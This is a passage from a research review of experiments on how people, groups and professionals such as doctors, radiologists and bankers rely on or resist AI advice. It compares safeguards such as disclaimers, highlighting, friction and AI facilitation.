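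All the advice in the experiment was sound, and the AI withheld it at random. The results therefore show a way to reduce under-reliance among people who consider themselves experts, but not whether it helps people catch errors. With a less reliable model, the same increase in acceptance could do harm. People's actual performance on the tasks did not predict their reaction, so an organisation can't assume that its best staff will be the ones who respond well.

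Withholding advice also means losing some correct suggestions. It makes most sense when the model can identify the cases it handles poorly and a capable person is available to take them.

### Forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept a suggestion, for example by having them wait or complete a checklist. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did.

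According to Communications of the ACM, the experiment involved about 200 people and a simulated AI, and participants disliked the interruptions. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the interruptions may be least effective for the people who need them most. The magazine also describes a later system from the same group that estimates how much each person will rely on the AI and intervenes more with those who rely on it most.

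Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, compared three safeguards in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two law-test questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in four versions:

- **Plain advice** gave an answer and an explanation.
- **A disclaimer** added a reminder to verify the information.
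- **Highlighting** marked the words the model had been unsure of.
- **A hidden answer** gave the reasoning but left the person to work out the conclusion.

The table shows results for the law-test questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice.

| Version | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
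|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62%* |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 63%* |

Highlighting and hidden answers made people more cautious in general. Taken at face value, the figures mean that highlighting improves choices about whether to follow the advice only if the advice is right in fewer than 56% of disagreements. The threshold for hidden answers is about 70%, and a good model would be right more often than either threshold.

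Highlighting worked less well here than in the car search, perhaps because people know exactly what to look up when a measurement is marked as uncertain, but not when a word in a long argument is. Highlighting also led people to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and they took longer than with plain advice.

The disclaimer appeared to help in both respects while adding little time, and it significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice (p = 0.04). But this was one of 36 comparisons between a safeguard and plain advice, so the result could be due to chance alone. The disclaimer had no clear benefit in the bean task, and none of the three safeguards significantly improved final accuracy in either task.

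The researchers had also asked people not to consult outside sources, so the disclaimer may have made them think again but can't have made them verify anything. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears with every answer.

The hidden answer is a kind of partial explanation, which gives people some of the reasoning and leaves them to finish it. In the bean task, they had to do the last step of the calculation. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted bad advice rose from 15% to 43%. People spent nearly twice as much time on the advice, relative to their first answer. Bo and colleagues suggest that some saw no point in doing the sum, so the missing step may have led them to ignore the advice instead of examining it.

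### Friction in every exchange

A chatbot can also slow people down each time they use it. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of doing this with 24 people, who wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each version:

- The person had to write a prompt of at least 20 words and got back about half as many.
- The person had to draft a response before the model replied.
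- The reply was visible only while the person held down four keys.
- The reply disappeared every 15 seconds until the person moved a slider.
- The model gave one sentence at a time.
- The model only asked questions.

All six versions made people feel more ownership of their writing than an ordinary chatbot did, but also increased their workload. On average, people took longer with every version than without AI. They took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, more than twice that with the long-prompt version, and about six minutes with the question-only version. For a task this short, switching the chatbot off would have saved people time and, judging by the ratings, made them feel even more ownership.

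The question-only version had the clearest effect on memory. People later recalled about 78% of what they had written with it, compared with 38% with the ordinary chatbot and 88% without AI. Better recall could matter to an employee who has to defend a document in a meeting. But the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether better recall came with better checking.

People also found ways around the obstacles. One person padded short prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the model had already written. A log would record both as long prompts. Others made better use of the constraints. When limited to one sentence at a time, people sent an average of six prompts instead of two, and some built an argument step by step from a claim to evidence to an example.

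The frictions seem to work best when the extra effort goes into the task. Asking people for their own view first increased frustration the least. Making a finished reply disappear added effort but not much thought, and one participant called it a waste of time.

### An assistant that only asks questions

A much larger trial also tested a question-only assistant. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that runs behavioural experiments, gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US a series of scenarios that tend to produce biased decisions. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. One had no AI, one could choose to chat with Google's Gemini, one had to send Gemini at least one message per scenario, and one had to use a reflective version instructed to ask open questions and avoid giving solutions.

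Ordinary Gemini answers reduced several biases. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel meeting room before a better one became available for free. Without AI, those who had already paid in full were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than those who had paid a small deposit. The gap was 16 points among participants who had to consult ordinary Gemini. In another scenario, a taxi driver took the more reliable route but got stuck. Getting stuck raised the share of participants choosing the worse route next time by 32 points without AI, but by only 10 with Gemini's answers.

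The reflective assistant had no significant effect in either scenario. Its one clear success came in a moral dilemma in which killing one person would save five. People are usually far more likely to approve of diverting a train towards someone than of pushing someone in front of it. The assistant narrowed that gap by an estimated 14 points, perhaps by making people compare the two cases. This is an improvement only if the two acts are morally alike.

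Ordinary answers could also make a bias worse. When a magazine offered a print subscription for the same price as print and online together, Gemini sometimes warned that the print-only option was there to push people towards the bundle, and then recommended the bundle. People who had to consult Gemini were influenced more by the print-only option than people without AI were.

BIT then removed the AI and retested two of the biases with new scenarios, about a gym membership and a cinema ticket. It found no significant differences between the groups, so there was no sign that any benefit carried over. This was a weak test of the reflective assistant, because the assistant had shown no clear effect on those two biases earlier and BIT did not retest the moral dilemma.

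In the trial, compulsory conversation also made people slower and more likely to drop out. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without AI, compared with 70% of those who had to chat with an assistant that gave ordinary answers and 65% of those who had to chat with the reflective assistant. Both compulsory versions took nearly ten minutes, against six without AI, so most of the delay came from having to chat at all. The people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this could shrink or reverse some of the effects.

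### Choosing a safeguard

A safeguard helps only if the person can do something useful once they stop to check. Reviewers who don't know the reporting rules won't catch a mistake in applying them, even if the software highlights it. An organisation should therefore start with the kind of error it fears most and ask what a person would need in order to find it. A link to the source may help them find a wrong figure. To spot a wrong judgement, they may need the strongest argument for each alternative, or a colleague who knows the subject.

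The test should then compare suggestions with and without the safeguard during normal work. It should include a few planted errors and record how much good advice people reject. It should also last long enough for the novelty to wear off, because people may learn to ignore a warning or get around an obstacle.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one verdict | Increased deference to wrong advice in innovation screening; mixed results elsewhere | Reading time and unjustified confidence | Where the reader can check each reason against a source |
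| Comments on every option | Best error correction on the law test, but only 20 people per group | More to read | Questions with a few clear options and all the evidence at hand |
| Highlighting uncertain text | Doubled accuracy on a car search with an uncertain, wrong figure; made people reject advice more generally on law questions | Some extra time; lower ratings when the highlights were hard to interpret | Separate facts that people can look up quickly |
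| Medium-length answers | Better error detection in one very small study | Little | Worth testing, but not yet a basis for a rule |
| Withholding weak suggestions | Kept self-rated experts receptive to sound advice; no test of error catching | Loses some right suggestions | Models that can identify their weak cases, with a capable person to take over |
| General disclaimer | Small benefit on law questions, none clear on estimates | Almost none at first; people may learn to ignore it | Occasional users, as an addition to other safeguards |
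| Delays, checklists and hidden answers | Reduced over-reliance | More time, lower acceptance and some good advice lost | Rare, high-stakes decisions where the model often errs |
| Friction in every exchange | More ownership and often better recall; no test of error catching | Slower than writing without AI on short tasks; people found workarounds | Work that the person must later explain or defend |
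| Question-only assistant | Clear effect on one moral dilemma; no sign of carry-over | Gives up useful answers; more people quit | Reflection and training, when there is time and no urgent need for an answer |

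## What changes when a group decides with a model

A colleague can spot an error that one person missed, but the group benefits only if it acts on the objection. Suppose a model makes a wrong suggestion and each of three people has a 40% chance of noticing. If their chances are independent, at least one of them notices 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). But if the group goes with the majority, it rejects the suggestion only when at least two people notice, which happens 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³), slightly less often than one person working alone would reject it.

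A group gains most when one member's doubt is enough to make everyone recheck the model's suggestion, but it gains little if its members tend to miss the same errors, as they might after reading the same summary.

### When the model recommends an answer

Groups sometimes follow a recommendation more readily than individuals do. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three people worked alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three that had to agree on each answer by text chat. Before answering, everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a statistical risk tool that many American states have used. COMPAS was right about 57% of the time on the defendants in the experiment.

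| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 53% | 68% |
| Right answers overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups agreed with the tool more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the small difference in overall accuracy could easily be chance. Individuals rejected 47% of the wrong predictions, while groups rejected only 32%. Voting alone doesn't explain the gap, because the majority of three such individuals voting independently would reject about 46%.

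This extra reliance would help if the tool were better. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, groups would get 72% of the answers right and individuals 61%. Groups would do worse than individuals only if the tool was right less than about 54% of the time.

The chat logs suggest how the tool influenced the groups. Many began by discussing its prediction, and some used it to settle disagreements. "Since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. This is a reasonable way to break a tie if the tool does better than a coin toss, but it ends the discussion when the disagreement might have led someone to re-examine the case.

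One confident objection could be enough for a group to overrule the tool. In one group, the first message repeated the tool's prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Another member pointed out that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was committed as a juvenile, and the group changed its answer. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the tool when their members have weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when somebody has a strong one. Groups were also almost equally accurate for Black and White defendants, while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants.

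In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) found less over-reliance in groups. They gave 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles to 46 master's students, who worked alone or in groups of four. A simulated assistant gave reasoned answers, 13 right and six wrong. Every student first answered each puzzle individually. Some groups then saw the assistant's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. Others discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer, then had another minute after seeing the assistant's.

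| | Individual answers combined | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with the assistant | – | 69% |
| Groups that saw the assistant's answer first | 58% | 79% |
| Groups that talked first | 50% | 75% |
| Assistant alone | – | 68% |

Groups were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the assistant's wrong one. Groups that talked first made this mistake least often, but they also kept more of their own wrong answers. The sample was tiny (the paper mentions six groups, though its error counts fit seven), and neither kind of group did significantly better than the assistant alone.

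Natali and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that discussion with peers improved performance most. In the groups that talked first, discussion reduced errors from 38 to 32 out of 76 answers. Errors then fell to 19 in the next minute, when the students could see the assistant's answer. The students were still talking, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the advice from that of more discussion.

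The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The students had written down their own answers before seeing the assistant's, while the people judging defendants had not. A student who had solved a puzzle could show the others why the answer was right, but nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. The groups judging defendants also had to be unanimous, which made the recommendation useful as a tiebreaker. Organisations therefore have most reason to worry about a group that sees the recommendation first, has no way to prove an answer and needs to agree.

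Group members can also have less to say to one another when they work with a model. In *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), a study of classroom debates, one participant said that the AI gave so many answers at once that "our team skips the thinking phase". Another said that the team's closing summary had turned into reading out the AI's script.

### A model that argues back

A language model can supply an objection when no member does. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 groups, again using predictions about defendants. Members gave their own answers, saw a statistical model's recommendation and then discussed the case. In most groups, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 argued against either the recommendation or the majority's first opinion. It either asked a few questions at the start of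 the discussion or took part throughout.

Only the version that argued against the recommendation throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy compared with no devil's advocate, by at most about seven percentage points (p = 0.047). This was one of a dozen such comparisons, so the result could be due to chance. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong recommendations.

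The groups with that version of the devil's advocate also had a less pleasant time. They wrote much more than groups without a devil's advocate, but rated the information from their teammates as less precise and less useful.

### When each member knows something different

In the experiments so far, every member had the same facts about the case, but in many real meetings each person knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile task, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In this task, the facts that all members share favour one option, but the full set favours another.

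Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more strengths.

| Strengths | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three members | 3 | 1 |
| Known only to the first member | 0 | 1 |
| Known only to the second member | 0 | 1 |
| Known only to the third member | 0 | 1 |
| **What each member sees at first** | **3** | **2** |
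| **All the facts together** | **3** | **4** |

Before the discussion, all three members prefer A, so a quick vote would be unanimous and wrong. Sharing only some of the missing facts may not be enough to change that. If the first two members mention theirs, they each count three strengths for A and three for B. Only the third member counts four for B. If that person stays quiet, the group may well keep its original choice.

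Groups often make poor decisions because they spend their time on facts everybody already has, and because people tend to mention facts that support their own first preference. A model can help with these problems without recommending anything. It can prompt quiet members to speak, keep a list of what people have said and prompt the group to re-examine an early agreement. Researchers call this facilitation.

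### Models that manage the discussion

Two large experiments used hidden profile tasks to test facilitation by a model and got different results. In both, the model had access to the discussion but not to the members' private facts or the right answer.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026, first released in 2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each city gained a point for every advantage and lost one for every drawback. When all the facts were counted, the best city scored 6 and the second-best scored 2, but the second-best looked best to every member at the start. Groups had ten minutes to discuss by text. Some had no help, some saw a single reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator with no special training, and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o.

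Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups. One likely reason is that the model called on people by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Among unaided groups, 31% chose the best city, compared with 21% of those with the reminder, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with GPT-4o. These differences could be due to chance, but given these results, GPT-4o is unlikely to have raised the share of right decisions by more than about seven percentage points.

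Many groups chose another city even when the facts their members mentioned favored the best one. If every group had added up the points from those facts, 60% of unaided groups and 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city, so the additional facts rarely changed which city had the most points. Points about the city that members had preferred at the start were also nearly twice as strongly associated with the final choice as points about the best city. Members seem to have held on to their first impression while they listened.

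In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a university post. A facilitator running on OpenAI's GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. After each message, the model scored how helpful each action would be and stepped in only when a score was high enough.

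Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. When a model facilitated by writing to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same when it wrote privately to each member. Because there were so few groups, the true gain for either version could be anywhere from about 4 to 44 percentage points.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
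| First preferences | Everyone's facts favour the same wrong city | Each member's facts favour a different candidate |
| When the model writes | Every 90 seconds, and when somebody addresses it | When it rates a message as helpful |
| What it does | Invites people to speak and tracks pros and cons | Summarises, nudges and argues for alternatives |
| What counts as right | A majority reports the best option | All three members vote for the best option |
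| Bonus for a right decision | None | $1.50 each |
| Right without help | 31% | 32.6% |
| Right with the model | 23% | 56.5% |

The newer facilitator may have worked because it challenged early agreement, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Its groups probably also had an easier task. When each member favours a different candidate, the group has to discuss the choice, and at least one person has a reason to argue for the best one, whereas the city groups started out agreeing on the wrong answer.

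The scoring may also explain part of the gain. A group counted as wrong even if two of its three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a model as facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. The model may therefore have helped some groups win over a last holdout without improving their judgement of the candidates. A panel that decides by majority might see a smaller benefit. The experiment also didn't compare the model with a human facilitator or a simple checklist, so it can't show that a model was necessary.

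### One shared assistant or several private ones

Córdova and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the shared and private facilitators, but the two types changed the discussion in different ways. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, not clearly more than unaided groups, but spent less of the discussion repeating what everybody knew.

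People preferred the shared facilitator. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member was getting different messages. But public messages have drawbacks too. In the experiment with the cities, some people said they felt singled out when called on in front of the others, and groups rated the model as more distracting than a human facilitator. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans. A sensible compromise would be to send short nudges privately and summaries to everyone.

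Private assistants carry a greater risk when they recommend answers. In the invented hiring panel, each member might give their own notes to a private assistant and ask which candidate is better. All three assistants would recommend A, because each had only one member's facts. The members might then arrive at the meeting believing that three separate analyses confirmed their choice. A shared assistant with all three sets of notes could find that B is better. Neither facilitation experiment tested this, because neither model had the facts.

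Several AI opinions can still be useful if their errors differ. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw advice from three AIs predicted incomes more accurately than people who saw advice from one (73.7% vs. 70.6%). They also did better on a dating task, but showed no clear benefit in predicting reoffending. Three colleagues who use the same assistant on the same file would probably gain less, because they would tend to get the same mistakes.

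Separate chats can also cause teammates' work to diverge. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) watched 18 pairs of software professionals design a bicycle parking app in up to 90 minutes. The pairs could use GPT-3.5 however they liked. Two pairs didn't use it for the design, ten mainly shared one chat, and six used separate chats, at least while working together.

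In pairs that shared a chat, one person typed, often while sharing the screen, and both could discuss the request and the reply. This helped them keep a common understanding of the design. One pair entered similar requests in separate chats but got designs that increasingly diverged, so they switched to a single chat. Another pair deliberately entered similar requests in separate chats to compare the answers.

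The pairs differed more in how much work they gave the model than in how they shared it. Five used it to look things up, eight had it draft parts of the design, and three had it produce the whole document. Most checked its output carefully and rarely used drafts unchanged. But only three pairs asked for alternatives, and starting from a draft tended to settle the design early. Jackson and colleagues did not score the designs, so the study can't show which arrangement worked best. One participant did say a partner's insights helped keep the participant's own wrong assumptions from misleading the model.

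### Choices for a meeting

Each member of a hiring panel could first write down a provisional choice and every relevant fact about each candidate, without seeing a recommendation. A shared assistant could then combine the facts into one table, giving the source of each and marking any that only one person had listed. For the invented panel, the table would show straight away that B had four strengths and A had three. Someone should check the table against the original notes for omissions.

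If there is time, the panel should discuss this table before it sees any recommendation from the model. Members also need to say how each new fact changes their view of the candidates, since the groups choosing a city shared more facts without choosing better. If everyone agrees at once, the chair can ask to hear the best case for another candidate. A person or a model can make that case, but a person who believes it may be more persuasive.

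One objection to the model's recommendation should be enough to trigger a check, but not to reject the recommendation. Suppose each of three members independently notices 40% of wrong suggestions and mistakenly doubts 10% of right ones. At least one person would object to 78% of the wrong suggestions, but also to 27% of the right ones (1 − 0.9³). Rejecting the advice after every objection would discard a lot of good advice. Looking up the disputed fact takes longer but keeps most of the benefit of the objections.

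The panel should also decide in advance how to handle a tie. It could first ask which missing fact would settle the disagreement and whether anyone can find it. If nobody can, following the model is reasonable when it has a good record on similar cases. The panel should record in the minutes that the model broke the tie, so that an auditor doesn't mistake the result for three independent judgements in its favour.

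Many decisions don't justify the working hours a meeting takes, but a person who doubts a model's suggestion could ask a colleague. Lu, Wang and Yin (2023), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that letting people choose when to get a second opinion from a peer could reduce over-reliance, in some cases without making them reject more good advice. Ideally, the colleague would look at the case before hearing the model's suggestion.

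## Whether the findings hold in professional work

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online who knew little about the subject and had at most a few dollars at stake. Professionals know more about what they are deciding, may have learned how models fail, and can hurt someone if they decide wrongly. Doctors are the best-studied group, and their expertise helps them, but bad advice can still mislead them.

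### Doctors who received planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

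| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the adjusted differences imply that reasoning fell by about 28 points and correct diagnoses by about 37 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among doctors who read a wrong recommendation.

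The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent over-reliance. It can't show whether training reduces over-reliance, because every doctor had been trained. It also had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone or only missed out on good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

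In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) estimated what doctors would have done without an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the others, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor.

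If the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when they couldn't. So even without seeing the suggestion, doctors would have made most of the mistakes that look like adoption. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence, though it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without. But the cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

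### When the model makes its own mistakes

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a model that searched guidelines and a textbook before answering. The researchers planted no errors in the model's output. The doctors judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer, and could then change their own answers.

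The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time, and when their first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept their own 65% of the time. The doctors accepted good advice far more often than the people judging hotel reviews did and resisted bad advice slightly less often, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

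Their decisions depended heavily on the sources:

| Doctor's view of the cited sources | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues warn that a source on the right topic can make a wrong answer look verified even if the source doesn't establish the claim. This would be a serious problem, because many organisations ask for citations so that staff can check the answers. But the evidence is only a correlation. The doctors rated the sources after seeing the model's answer, so doctors who already believed the answer may have rated its sources more generously. The most worrying figure is also based on only 23 decisions.

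The bottom row shows a less obvious problem. When the doctors saw no support for the model's answer, ignoring it let them keep 23 right answers of their own, but also 33 wrong ones that it would have corrected. Missing or irrelevant citations are a reason to look further, but the researchers had asked these doctors not to consult anything else.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, also left the model's errors as they were. They gave 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of experience, 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

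| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no model | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for that conclusion, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so these radiologists had better advice to follow.

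The researchers tried to account for this with two analyses. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was right. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison left out the cases where the format made the most difference to GPT-4's accuracy, so neither analysis settles the question.

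Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities usually chose the first, even when it was wrong. This suggests that having a model comment on every option, which worked well on the law test, may not work as well in professional practice. The ranking may have caused the errors by marking one option as the favourite. A hospital could test this by showing the same list in random order.

### What experience changes

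More experienced doctors tend to be better at resisting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

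| Readers | Right rating with a right suggestion | Right rating with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The gap between the columns may overstate the harm compared with working alone, because right suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The researchers also invented the suggestions, so the percentages don't describe any product in use.

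Experienced doctors also benefit from model suggestions. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the accuracy of 27 mid-career doctors from 42% to 69%, and that of 15 senior doctors from 59% to 83%. The doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice, so some of the gain may have come from the second look.

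People with less experience may recognize that a model has influenced them without knowing whether it made their judgment better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed.

Expertise can also lead to under-reliance. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial of GPT-4 with 50 doctors, is often taken as an example. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored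 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access could therefore have gained far more than they did.

This gap persisted after two years of improvements in models. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real questions to specialists. The doctors did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. Those who used the model averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and left out many of its appropriate recommendations. Adding every recommendation the model gave them would have produced plans that scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and the model's.

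The scoring may explain part of this shortfall. The marking scheme listed everything a thorough plan should contain, so doctors lost points when they left out routine advice they took for granted. A sensible short plan could therefore look like a failure to use the model.

In the same study, more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, which suggests that doctors should check for what a plan leaves out. Still, following any of the systems carried less potential for severe harm than doing nothing. Their advice could have caused such harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

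### Consultants, bankers and their customers

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports the best-known experiment outside medicine, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the tasks were ones GPT-4 could handle, consultants with access to it completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. On a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

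The researchers called the boundary between tasks the model does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Models have improved so much since then that the boundary they found is out of date, but a consultant still can't tell from the wording of an assignment whether the model will get it right. The quality ratings are also an imperfect measure, because fluent writing may impress graders even when the advice would fail for the client.

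A professional who reviews AI advice can also change how much other people rely on it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank, whose customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. The bankers did not make the advice worse, which is evidence against the worry that experts will make good recommendations worse by overruling them.

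Yang and colleagues found that this was largely because the banker's presence made the advice more emotionally appealing. The customers in this experiment benefited, but if the advice had been poor, the same appeal would have led more of them into poor investments, even if the banker had barely looked at the advice. A bank that measures only how many customers take its advice could not tell whether the advice helped or harmed them.

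An online experiment with two index funds, one better in every respect, shows how much the quality of the advice matters. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found that a chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale did not weaken its influence. The participants were ordinary people with no banker to check the advice.

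### Good results in hospitals and software companies

Doctors may take less care with a vignette than with a real patient, because their mistakes can't hurt anyone. Studies of real work avoid this problem, and several have found good results, though their measures of success could miss some kinds of over-reliance.

The largest study is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The AI read images and was not a language model. Radiologists working with it detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, radiologists using the AI had to do 44% fewer readings.

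A higher detection rate doesn't rule out over-reliance. Radiologists may have dismissed some cancers because the AI rated the image as low risk, but found more than enough others with its help to make up for them. Finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman also raises the detection rate. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, because they come to light whether or not anyone suspected a mistake. These were 12% less common with AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign of hidden harm.

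The trial is strong evidence that people and AI can work well together on a narrow, well-tested task. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that answers any question a doctor types. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial closer to that case, in which doctors used a language model in real consultations. The researchers checked whether a computer could tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The computer did little better than guessing, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

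The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, and it does make wholesale copying unlikely. But comparing overall patterns would easily miss one bad diagnosis copied in every hundred, and the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored useful suggestions.

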